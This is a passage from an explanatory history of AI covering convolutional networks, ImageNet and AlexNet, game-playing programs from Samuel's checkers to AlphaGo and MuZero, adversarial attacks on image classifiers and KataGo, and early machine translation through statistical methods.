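Suppose every row of an image has the pixel values 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10, so the left half is dark and the right half is bright. Over the first three columns, the filter gives 0. One step to the right, its right-hand column covers the first bright pixels, and the total is 10 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 40. The next step also gives 40. At the last position all nine pixels are 10, so the positive and negative numbers cancel and the total is 0. The output is 0, 40, 40, 0, and the 40s mark the edge.

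A *convolutional network* starts with random weights in its filters and adjusts them by backpropagation. Each filter uses the same weights everywhere in the image, so a network that learns to detect a curve in one corner can detect it in the others. This also reduces the number of weights to learn. The first layer of LeNet-5, a digit reader from 1998, applies six filters of 5 by 5 pixels to an image of 32 by 32. With one threshold per filter, that makes 6 × 26 = 156 numbers to learn. The layer has 4,704 outputs, and connecting each separately to all 1,024 pixels would take about 4.8 million weights.

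### From the neocognitron to bank cheques

Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built the first network of this kind. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) alternated layers that detect features with layers that respond even if a feature has moved slightly. After several such layers, the network could recognise a pattern in any position and despite small changes in shape or size. It learned by grouping similar patterns without labels, so nobody could train it directly to reduce its errors on a particular task.

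In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories used backpropagation to train a network on 7,291 handwritten digits from American postcodes. It misread 5.0 per cent of 2,007 new ones. Reducing the error to 1 per cent meant leaving the most doubtful 12 per cent for a person to read. LeNet-5 misread 0.95 per cent of the digits on a different, larger test, or 0.8 per cent after training on extra, slightly distorted copies. American banks used these networks to process cheques, as IEEE Spectrum notes.

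Yet most vision researchers ignored convolutional networks until 2012, partly because the networks' lead on digits was small. Support vector machines, a rival method with a more tractable theory, had an error rate of about 1.1 per cent on the same test, and a version adapted to images reached 0.8 per cent.

The networks also had too few labelled photographs to learn from. Caltech-101, a popular test in the 2000s, had 101 categories, and researchers usually trained on 30 images of each or fewer. In 2009 a convolutional network from LeCun's group classified about 65 per cent of the test images correctly, roughly the same as a well-known method based on SIFT. With so few examples, features designed by a person worked about as well as learned ones.

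Computing power was probably an even harder limit. LeNet-5 took two to three days to train on one processor of a 1998 server. AlexNet, the network that changed researchers' minds in 2012, needed about 2,000 times as many multiplications per image and processed about 90 times as many images during training. Training AlexNet on the 1998 processor would have taken more than a thousand years.

### ImageNet

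Fei-Fei Li began building ImageNet at Princeton in 2007, when most researchers were working on better algorithms rather than larger datasets. Her team took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and collected candidate pictures for each category from image search engines. Only about one candidate in ten matched its category.

The team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the pictures. Each worker read a definition and marked the images that contained the object. Several workers judged each image. The team required more votes for difficult categories, since people agree more easily about "cat" than about "Burmese cat". By 2010 ImageNet had about 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories.

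The team checked a sample of 80 categories and found that 99.7 per cent of the labels were correct. But in 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that about 6 per cent of the labels in a widely used set of ImageNet test images were wrong. Part of the difference may be because the workers only had to confirm that an object was present, while the test counts only one label per picture as correct, even if the picture shows several things.

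In 2010 the team started an annual contest with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. A program could name five categories per image, and its *top-five error* was the share of images for which all five were wrong. The lowest error was 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011, and both winning entries used hand-designed features.

### AlexNet

In 2012 AlexNet won the ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, while the runner-up, which combined several kinds of hand-designed features, had 26.2 per cent. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network, which has five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million weights. All but about 2.3 million of the weights are in the fully connected layers.

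Alex Krizhevsky's team trained AlexNet on graphics processors, which chip companies had developed for video games. These processors do the same simple calculation on many numbers at once, which is what convolution requires. In 2009, researchers at Stanford had trained another kind of network up to 70 times faster on a graphics processor than on an ordinary one. Krizhevsky used two cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The network was too big for one card, so each held half of the filters, and the cards exchanged results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days.

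A network this large could easily have memorised its training images. To prevent this, the team trained it on random crops and mirror images of each picture. They also used *dropout*, which switches off a random half of the units in two of the fully connected layers at each training step, so that no unit can rely on particular others. The network overfitted badly if either technique was left out.

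Krizhevsky and colleagues also measured what several other ingredients contributed:

| Ingredient | Reduction in top-five error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Full network on two cards, compared with half the filters on one | 1.2 |
| Scaling each output by those of neighbouring filters | 1.2 |
| Letting the areas that each layer summarises overlap | 0.3 |
| Averaging the answers of five networks | 1.8 |

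Removing any one of the middle convolutional layers raised the error by about 2 points on a stricter measure that allows only one guess. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger part of ImageNet. A single AlexNet had an error of 18.2 per cent, still 8 points lower than the runner-up's.

So the refinements in the table explain only a small part of the lead. Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman found in 2014 that one of them, the scaling step, did nothing for their own, deeper networks. Most of the advantage must have come from what every version of AlexNet shared, namely learned features, over a million labelled images and enough computing power to use them. The team did not test how much each of these mattered. Rectified units also helped by speeding up training.

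Almost every entry in the next year's contest used neural networks, according to IEEE Spectrum. By 2017 many entries had error rates of 5 per cent or less, and the organisers ended the contest. Researchers no longer had to write rules for edges and shapes, because the networks learned their own.

### Whether the networks see as people do

Critics objected that the networks did well on ImageNet without seeing as people do. In 2019 Andrei Barbu and colleagues tested this with ObjectNet, a set of 50,000 photographs that people took at home. They were told, for example, to lay a chair on its side or put an object in an unusual room. Leading classifiers were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

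That gap has largely closed, and odd angles and backgrounds are no longer a serious problem for the best models. Meta's Perception Encoder, a 2025 model trained on billions of captioned images, classifies about 88 per cent of ObjectNet images correctly, compared with about 85 per cent for ImageNet. The scores are not quite comparable, because the ObjectNet test uses only the 113 categories that the two collections share.

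The evidence about shape is more mixed. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always identified the picture by its shape, while a standard network usually went by the texture. Training on pictures with randomised textures made networks rely more on shape and recognise corrupted images more accurately.

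*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the original finding and favours suppressing cues over setting them against each other. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Konkle and colleagues point out another weakness of the conflict test: a network can score better simply by getting worse at texture. They made pairs of pictures by rearranging the same 16 square pieces, so that one might show a wolf and the other an elephant. A model had to name both correctly, so it could not succeed by recognising the pieces alone.

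Researchers tested 86 models. One trained on ImageNet's labels got 23.6 per cent of the pairs right. SigLIP, which learned from images and their captions, got 77.8 per cent, close to the human score, although the two models were about equally accurate on ImageNet. Training with randomised textures barely helped. How a model learns therefore seems to matter a lot, and some models of 2025 recognise whole shapes while others still don't. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard networks still relied mostly on texture in tests with small images, and that guidance from language moved them towards shape.

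*Adversarial images* have been the hardest problem to fix. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a network misclassify a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues explained in 2014 how such small changes can add up. Suppose a unit has 150,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every input by 0.01 at random typically shifts the unit's total by about 0.04. But an attacker who knows the weights can raise the inputs with positive weights and lower the others, which shifts the total by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15.

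In a 2023 study by Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues, adversarial changes to pictures slightly influenced people's choices between two pictures, but such changes affect networks far more. The main defence is to include adversarial images in training, which helps but usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary pictures. In 2025 the best classifiers on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, got nearly 80 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures right, but only about 60 per cent when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255.

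## Go and learning from play, 1959 to 2020

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Stones stay where they are unless the opponent surrounds and captures them, and the player who controls more of the board wins. Researchers struggled with the game for decades, and several years after Deep Blue's victory at chess, Go programs still played at the level of casual amateurs. Researchers later tried convolutional networks, which can process the grid much as they process a photograph.

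### Why chess methods failed

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives Go about 250 legal moves per turn and about 150 moves per game, both well above the figures for chess, which makes about 10^360 possible games. Even with perfect move ordering, each extra ply would multiply the work of an alpha-beta search by about 16 (the square root of 250), and a search of eight plies would cover about 8 billion final positions, compared with 3 million in chess.

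Nobody could write a good evaluation function for Go, and this held programs back more than the number of possible moves did, since Deep Blue could have examined 8 billion positions in 40 seconds. Counting the pieces gives a useful score in chess. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) explains that in Go, a player who is behind on territory often has a better strategic position to make up for it, and an early stone can affect the result hundreds of moves later. The best formulas judged positions at the level of a beginner. Bad judgment also leads to bad move ordering, and alpha-beta search needs good ordering to work efficiently.

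### Samuel's checkers program

If nobody can write the formula, a program might learn it. Arthur Samuel of IBM tried this with checkers (draughts) in the 1950s. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes his minimax program, whose evaluation function added up weighted terms such as control of the centre. Samuel supplied 38 terms, and the program used 16 at a time.

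The program adjusted the weights by comparing its score for a position with the score it calculated one turn later by looking ahead. If the later score was higher, the formula had probably undervalued the first position, so the program gave more weight to the terms that had counted in that position's favour. When a term repeatedly proved the least useful, the program moved it to the back of the reserve list and replaced it with the next term on the list. The program practised against a second version of itself, whose weights stayed fixed during each game. When the learning version won, the other copied its weights.

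After 28 games, people described the program as "a better-than-average player", although its learning was erratic. Samuel noticed that a formula that just counted the squares on the board would always match its own later scores but would be useless for choosing moves. To keep the program from learning such a formula, he kept the term for being ahead on pieces fixed, so that the program could not learn to ignore it.

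Samuel found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own terms. Eight years later, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reported that the program played much better but still could not beat the masters.

### Temporal-difference learning

Samuel's program was an early example of *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions instead of from labelled examples. (Researchers later used this method to train language models to reason.) The reward often arrives late, so a player who loses after sixty moves does not know which move was to blame. Researchers call this the *credit assignment problem*.

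In 1988 Richard Sutton developed a general method for this problem, called *temporal-difference learning*. The program estimates its chance of winning in each position. If the estimate rises after the next move, the earlier estimate was probably too low, and the program can correct it without waiting for the game to end. The simplest version is:

new V(s) = V(s) + α × [V(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the estimate for position s, s′ is the next position and α (alpha) is the step size. If V(s) is 0.60, V(s′) is 0.70 and α is 0.1, V(s) becomes 0.60 + 0.1 × (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.61. After the last move, the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) replaces V(s′). Over many games, the results gradually change the estimates for earlier and earlier positions, back to the opening.

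Backgammon has more than 10^20 positions, too many to store an estimate for each. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes how a neural network can calculate the estimates instead. After each move, every weight w changes by:

α × (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × (gₜ + λgₜ₋₁ + λ²gₜ₋₂ + …)

Yₜ is the network's estimate at step t, and gₜ is the slope of that estimate with respect to w, which backpropagation computes. The number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, controls how much of the correction applies to earlier positions. Suppose the estimate again rises from 0.60 to 0.70, λ is 0.7, and the slope is 0.5 for the current position and 0.2 for the only earlier position. The weight then increases by 0.1 × 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.0064.

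### TD-Gammon and its dice

Gerald Tesauro of IBM used this rule in TD-Gammon, which debuted publicly in 1992. Backgammon has 21 different dice rolls with about 20 legal moves each, or some 400 possibilities per turn, so the program could not search deeply and had to judge positions well.

The network started with random weights and chose the moves for both sides. The first games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, while games between people last 50 or 60. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units that received only the positions of the pieces was about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Its hidden units had learned their own features, which Samuel's program could not do.

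TD-Gammon became stronger when Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed features and a short search. In 1992 it lost to top players by only 7 points over 38 games. A later version lost a 40-game session by one point to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For thirty years, experts had played some opening rolls by risking a single piece on an important point of the board. Its analysis favoured a different move, and the old one almost disappeared from tournaments.

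The method did not produce a master at chess or Go. Tesauro identified several reasons why backgammon was easier. The dice keep leading the program into new positions. Without them, it might repeat the same few lines of play and never find a better strategy. The dice also make the chance of winning change smoothly between similar positions, while in chess moving one pawn can turn a win into a loss. And in backgammon, a formula that gives each piece a fixed value for its location already plays better than a typical human beginner, so the network had a good starting point. In Go, however, a stone's value depends heavily on the stones around it. Networks that learned Go by this method reached only a weak amateur level on small boards, according to Silver and colleagues.

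### Monte Carlo tree search

A program can also judge a position without a formula by finishing the game many times with random moves, called *playouts*, and counting the wins. If White wins 70 per cent of the playouts, White is probably ahead, even though both sides play terribly. But a move can do well on average and still lose to the one good reply. Precise figures also require many playouts. Coulom estimates in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* that measuring the winning rate to within one percentage point takes about 10,000 playouts per move.

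*Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006) combined playouts with a search tree. The program starts from the current position and follows promising moves through the tree. When it reaches a position outside the tree, it finishes the game with a playout. It records the result for every move along the path, then adds one new position to the tree. Moves that do well get more playouts, so the tree grows deepest around them, and the averages increasingly reflect good replies instead of random ones.

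The program still has to decide how often to try a move that looks bad, since the first few playouts may have been unlucky. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, supplied a rule for this in the same year. They adapted it from the problem of a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. The program picks the move with the highest score:

score = W/N + C × √(ln T / N)

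N is the number of playouts that have tried the move, W is how many of them it won, T is the total for all moves from that position, and C is a constant. The second part is a bonus for moves with few playouts. Suppose C is 1, move A has won 60 playouts out of 100, and move B has won 5 out of 10:

| Move | Winning rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | √(ln 110 / 100) = 0.22 | 0.82 |
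| B | 0.50 | √(ln 110 / 10) = 0.69 | 1.19 |

The program tries B, although A has the better record. If B goes on to win only 12 playouts out of 30, its score drops to 0.80, and the program returns to A.

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the chance of choosing the wrong move approaches zero as the number of playouts grows. In their tests on artificial games, the program needed about as many playouts to find the correct move as the number of final positions alpha-beta has to examine, so the combinatorial explosion remained. But the program could give a reasonable answer much earlier, and it did not need an evaluation function.

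The best Go programs rose from 6 kyu, a modest amateur rank, to 4 dan, a strong one, within about five years. That put them in the top 5 per cent of players on a popular server. They still needed a large head start to beat professionals on a full board. In 2010, for example, the program Zen won with six extra stones. Huang and Müller found in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go* that many programs handled several simultaneous fights badly.

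### AlphaGo

DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, added two convolutional networks to this kind of search. Its program, AlphaGo, used a *policy network* to suggest moves and a *value network* to predict the winner.

The policy network had 13 layers and learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs. It predicted the human player's next move 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier program. DeepMind then had a copy of the network play against its own earlier versions, and adjusted the weights to make the moves in won games more likely and those in lost games less likely. Without search, this copy won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a good program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

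The value network was harder to train. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team fixed this by having the program play 30 million games against itself and taking only one position from each. The error was then about 0.23 on both training and new positions.

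During a game, AlphaGo added a bonus to each move's average result, in proportion to P / (1 + N), where P is the move's probability from the policy network and N is the number of times the search has visited it. A move with a probability of 40 per cent therefore gets the same bonus after 39 visits as an untried move with 1 per cent. The bonus focused the search on a few plausible moves without ruling out the rest. The program scored each new position by averaging the value network's prediction with the result of one fast playout. The search worked better with the original policy network than with the stronger, self-trained copy, presumably because people consider a wider range of moves.

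In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. It was the first program to beat a professional on a full board without a head start, which experts had thought was at least ten years away. Fan Hui won two of five informal games played with less thinking time. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one.

Silver and colleagues measured how much each part contributed by removing it and having the different versions play each other:

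| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete AlphaGo on one machine | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without playouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Policy network alone, without search | 1,517 |

The best rival program had a rating of 1,929. AlphaGo's rating fell more without the playouts than without the value network, so the old method still contributed a great deal at this stage. With one graphics processor instead of eight, the rating fell by about 700 points, nearly as much as it did without the policy network.

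AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. Go still had as many possible games as before, but AlphaGo could ignore most of them because it had learned to judge which moves and positions were promising.

### Removing the human games and the rules

In 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games or playouts and almost no hand-designed features. A single residual network produced both the move probabilities and the prediction of the winner. A search usually finds better moves than the network suggests by itself, so the network was trained to match the search's choices. This improved later searches, which gave the network better moves to learn from. After three days of playing itself from a random start, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

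AlphaGo Zero used random numbers to vary its moves during training. Tesauro had suggested something similar in 1995 for games without dice. AlphaGo Zero also used search to correct its mistakes and had a far deeper network than TD-Gammon's. These probably dealt with the other difficulties Tesauro had listed.

AlphaZero removed the remaining features specific to Go. A Go position keeps its meaning if the board is rotated or reflected, and AlphaGo Zero had used this to get more training examples from each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that AlphaZero did not use this technique and was still slightly stronger than AlphaGo Zero. The same program also learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it examined 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, the leading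 program, examined 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games and drew the rest. Critics said the conditions had handicapped Stockfish, but AlphaZero also won a 1,000-game match under fairer conditions, with 155 wins and six losses.

MuZero did not need the rules for its search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) explains that it turns the board or screen into a list of numbers and learns how each action changes them. It only has to predict what matters for choosing a move, such as the likely winner, not what the next board will look like. It matched AlphaZero's superhuman level in the board games and set records on Atari video games, where nobody had supplied rules to search with. It still received the list of legal moves in the current position and the result of each game.

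### When rewards are too rare

All these programs got a result at the end of every game, however badly they played. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a beginner may never score, and a program that never scores has no reward to learn from. To get the first points, the player has to climb down ladders, jump to a rope, avoid a rolling skull and reach a key. A random player that had to make 30 correct choices in a row, with an even chance of getting each one right, would succeed about once in a billion attempts. In 2015 DeepMind reported that its DQN program, which had learned to play many Atari games well, scored zero on this one.

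One remedy was to give the program an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. This helped, but Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber identified two weaknesses. A program can use up the extra rewards near a promising place and then forget how to get back. And if it adds random moves while travelling to a distant place, its character will probably die on the way.

Their method, Go-Explore, published in 2019, keeps a list of the places it has reached and how to get to them. It shrinks each screen to a coarse picture and treats screens with the same picture as one place. It picks a place from the list, returns there by restoring a saved state of the game, and only then tries random moves. Once it has found a high-scoring route, it trains a network to follow that route even when the game introduces random delays.

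Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 points, compared with about 4,700 for a human expert. With extra information about rooms and keys, it averaged over 650,000. Saved states made exploration much easier, and a robot, for example, does not have them, but a later version learned to return to earlier points by playing. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57, which used rewards for novelty and no saved states, exceeded the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. These methods reduced the obstacle considerably, but they still depend on a good choice of what counts as new, which is much harder to make in a world more varied than a video game.

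### Beating a superhuman program

KataGo is a free Go program that learned by playing itself and is much stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of their games. The attacker did not play Go well. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late to save the stones.

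The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned to use it without a computer's help and beat KataGo consistently.

KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training. This stopped the original attacker, but the researchers could train new ones. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that one of them won 65 per cent of its games against the version from December 2023. The developer then added examples of that attack, but a newer attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The researchers also found a different attack that makes KataGo give away two stones for no good reason. Replacing the convolutional network with another type did not remove the weakness.

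AlphaGo still achieved what researchers had set out to do, which was to beat the best human players at Go. But its wins did not show that Go programs understood the game better than any person in every position, although many people took them to mean this. Results against strong players are poor evidence about a program's worst mistakes, because strong players rarely create the strange positions that expose them. The defences helped somewhat, since later attackers won less often and had to work harder, but by 2024 nobody had made a superhuman Go program that a determined attacker could not beat.

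## Language that needs knowledge of the world, 1954 to 2022

A Go program can practise against itself because the rules determine who has won, but translation has no such rules for judging whether a result is right. A translator may also need to know things the text never mentions. Researchers took some years to appreciate how much this mattered.

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University had a computer translate several dozen short Russian sentences into English in front of reporters. The system had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and the organisers had picked the sentences to suit it. A typical one was "TNT is produced from coal". Hutchins writes in *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation* that such demonstrations led the public and potential sponsors to expect good translations within a few years.

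### The box in the pen

In 1952, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on machine translation. He toured the American research centres in late 1958. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, estimated that 200 to 250 people were working on it full time by then. Many research groups, he wrote, still aimed for fully automatic translation as good as a qualified person's, which he considered unattainable.

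*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) based its argument on one short sentence, "The box was in the pen." The sentence follows a passage in which a boy called John finds the toy box he has been looking for. Bar-Hillel assumed that "pen" could mean only a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. Any reader knows at once that the box is in a playpen, but Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would enable a computer to work this out.

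One of the argument's two premises is that choosing the right meaning of "pen" requires knowledge of relative sizes. A toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen, and neither the grammar nor the dictionary contains this information.

The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a machine could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text. Nearby words can even mislead a machine. If it takes "pen" to mean a writing instrument whenever a word related to writing is nearby, it will be right about "The pen was in the inkstand" but wrong about "The inkstand was in the pen", where "pen" means an enclosure.

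The other premise is that nobody could supply a machine with the knowledge. Colleagues usually asked Bar-Hillel why they shouldn't just add it. He answered that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and he called this idea "utterly chimerical". People know an endless number of facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might one day make the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make the right ones at the right time.

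Bar-Hillel admitted that such sentences might be rare in scientific writing, but he thought his colleagues underestimated how much work remained even there. A program might settle sixteen of the twenty words in a Russian sentence and leave three possible translations for each of the other four, reducing tens of thousands of possible versions to 81. He expected the last four words to take many times the effort of the first sixteen because they were the hard ones, even though the program would seem close to success.

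He advised having machines produce rough drafts for human editors. The machine should offer the editor several translations of a doubtful word and never choose one merely because it was the most frequent. A program that did so would produce smooth text with mistakes a reader could not detect.

In *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation* (1962), Bar-Hillel extended the argument to machines that learn, and called translation by such machines "still-born". Samuel's checkers program had improved with practice, but Samuel had given it the rules and the terms of its formula, so it only had to adjust the weight of each term. Bar-Hillel attributed children's ability to learn grammar from examples to a brain that evolution had specially prepared for language. He advised people to forget about teaching grammar to computers until they could build one that started out like a newborn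 child.

### What ALPAC measured

The American agencies that funded most of this research wanted to know whether to keep paying for it. In 1964 they set up a committee, ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), includes a careful experiment by the psychologist John Carroll, a member of the committee.

Carroll compared three human and three machine translations of 144 sentences from a Russian book about machines and thought. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian rated how intelligible each translated sentence was on a nine-point scale, without knowing where it came from. The human translations averaged 8.3, 8.2 and 7.4, and the machine translations 5.7, 5.5 and 4.7. A score of 5 meant a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. Some machine-translated sentences still scored higher than some human-translated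 ones.

The committee also reported a test of how well people understood Russian scientific papers. For physics, the results compared with a human translation were:

| Measure | Unedited machine output | Machine output after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10% lower | 3% lower |
| Reading speed | 21% lower | 11% lower |
| Comprehension | 29% lower | 13% lower |

Readers of machine translations had to cope with mistranslated words. In a paper on space biology, one system turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets". The US Air Force's system wrote of "cages of different fabrics" where the Russian meant cells of different tissues, because Russian uses one word for both "cell" and "cage" and another for both "tissue" and "fabric". These mistakes are easier to prevent than the one about the pen. A glossary restricted to biology would have prevented them, but translating "pen" correctly requires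 knowing how big a toy box is, which is not in any glossary.

Editing fixed many of the errors in machine translation but left no reason to use it. The Air Force paid about $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation and $33 for work by outside translators. The edited machine translations took 109 days on average. There was no shortage of translators either, since one government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in a typical month.

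ALPAC concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. It recommended funding the study of language with computers as a science, and separately funding practical help for human translators, such as automatic glossaries. Pierce thought the scientific work should receive $2.5 to $3 million a year. The committee did not endorse Bar-Hillel's claim of impossibility. It quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who wrote that the work had reached a "semantic barrier" and that machines would have to understand what they were translating. Yngve was nevertheless convinced that they would manage it some day.

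Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, accepts that the committee was right about the quality of machine translation but finds faults in its report. The committee compared the systems of 1964 unfavourably with the 1954 demonstration, which handled only a few prepared sentences. It considered only the American government's need to translate Russian documents and ignored commercial needs. Its much-quoted figure of $20 million spent on machine translation was probably nearer $12 or $13 million. Some projects had also lost their funding before the report appeared, including Georgetown's, which had received none since 1963. Still, the American government largely stopped funding machine translation for about twenty years after the report.

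### Translation by counting

The IBM group had transcribed speech by estimating which words follow which, and in 1987 it turned to translation. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that the group first expected to need English grammar for speech. A linguist in the group promised to "make a little grammar" but never did, so they counted three-word sequences, called *trigrams*, instead.

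A trigram model estimates the probability of a word from the two before it. If "in the" occurs 1,000 times in the training text and "in the morning" 40 times, the probability of "morning" after "in the" is 0.04. Most possible trigrams never occur in the training text. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion of them, so even 100 million words of text contain fewer than one in a thousand. If the model gave the missing trigrams a probability of zero, the program could never recognise a valid phrase that contained one. The group therefore took a weighted average of three frequencies: how often the word follows the previous two words, how often it follows the previous word alone, and how often it occurs in the whole text. If these are 0, 0.02 and 0.001, and their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the estimate is 0.0061.

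Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, applied the same reasoning to French and English. Given a French sentence f, the program looks for the English sentence e that is most probable. By Bayes' rule, this is the one with the highest value of:

P(e) × P(f given e)

P(e), from the *language model*, is the probability that someone would write this English sentence at all. P(f given e), from the *translation model*, is the probability that a translator would turn it into this French one. Take the French sentence "Il a pris une décision". The usual translation of "pris" is "took", but English speakers more often make decisions than take them. With invented probabilities, the comparison might be:

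| English sentence | P(e) | P(f given e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| He took a decision | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| He made a decision | 20 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.005 | 10 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The program chooses "He made a decision". Working backwards from English to French helps by splitting the task between two models. The translation model only has to supply plausible words, because the language model filters out bad English.

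The data came from the Canadian parliament, which publishes its debates in English and French. IBM obtained about 100 million words of English with the French equivalent and matched up three million pairs of sentences. Nobody had marked which words corresponded. For the first experiment, the program started by treating each of 9,000 French words as equally likely to translate any of 9,000 English ones. It used these probabilities to estimate how the words in each pair of sentences lined up, used the line-ups to improve the probabilities, and repeated the process. It ended up giving "le" a 61 per cent chance of translating "the", and "la" 18 per cent. It also found that the most likely translation of "hear" was "bravo", because English-speaking members of that parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!"

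In a second experiment, the system translated 73 new French sentences that used only common words, and 48 per cent of the translations were acceptable. In 1993 four of the researchers published a series of five increasingly detailed translation models, which were the foundation of the field for two decades.

Many specialists disliked the idea. In 1969 the linguist Noam Chomsky called the probability of a sentence an "entirely useless" notion, and most experts agreed, according to *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP* (Ney, 2012). A reviewer who rejected the group's first results in 1988 wrote that "the crude force of computers is not science". Brown and colleagues thought, apparently correctly, that statistical translation had failed in the 1950s only because computers were too slow and too little text was available in electronic form. But their system chose words by frequency, which Bar-Hillel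 had warned against, and it had the weakness he predicted. In American government tests in 1993, its translations read more smoothly than those of Systran, a well-established rule-based system, but conveyed less of the meaning.

Counting short sequences could not settle the pen sentence either. Suppose a system of this kind, translating into French, must choose between "stylo", a writing pen, and "parc", which can mean a playpen. In "La boîte était dans le…", the trigram model uses only "dans le" to predict the next word. The translation model compares "pen" with "stylo" and with "parc", one word at a time. Neither calculation involves the box. If the sentence is instead "The ink was in the pen", every number that affects the choice stays the same, so the program must choose the same word in both sentences and will get one of them wrong.

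Longer sequences help only a little. By 2007 Google was counting five-word sequences in two trillion words of text, and five words are enough to include both "boîte" and "parc". But the exact sequence has to occur in the text, and an extra adjective before "pen" would again leave the box outside the sequence.

### Attention

In 2014 several groups translated with neural networks alone. The usual design had two recurrent networks, often built from long short-term memory cells. One read the source sentence word by word and encoded all of it as a list of numbers. The other produced the translation from that list.

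The list was the same length for every sentence, 8,000 numbers in the system built by Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google. Other researchers found that translations made this way got much worse as sentences got longer. Sutskever's team improved theirs considerably by feeding in the source sentence backwards, which put its first words closer to the first words of the translation. The improvement suggests that the network had trouble retaining the start of the sentence.

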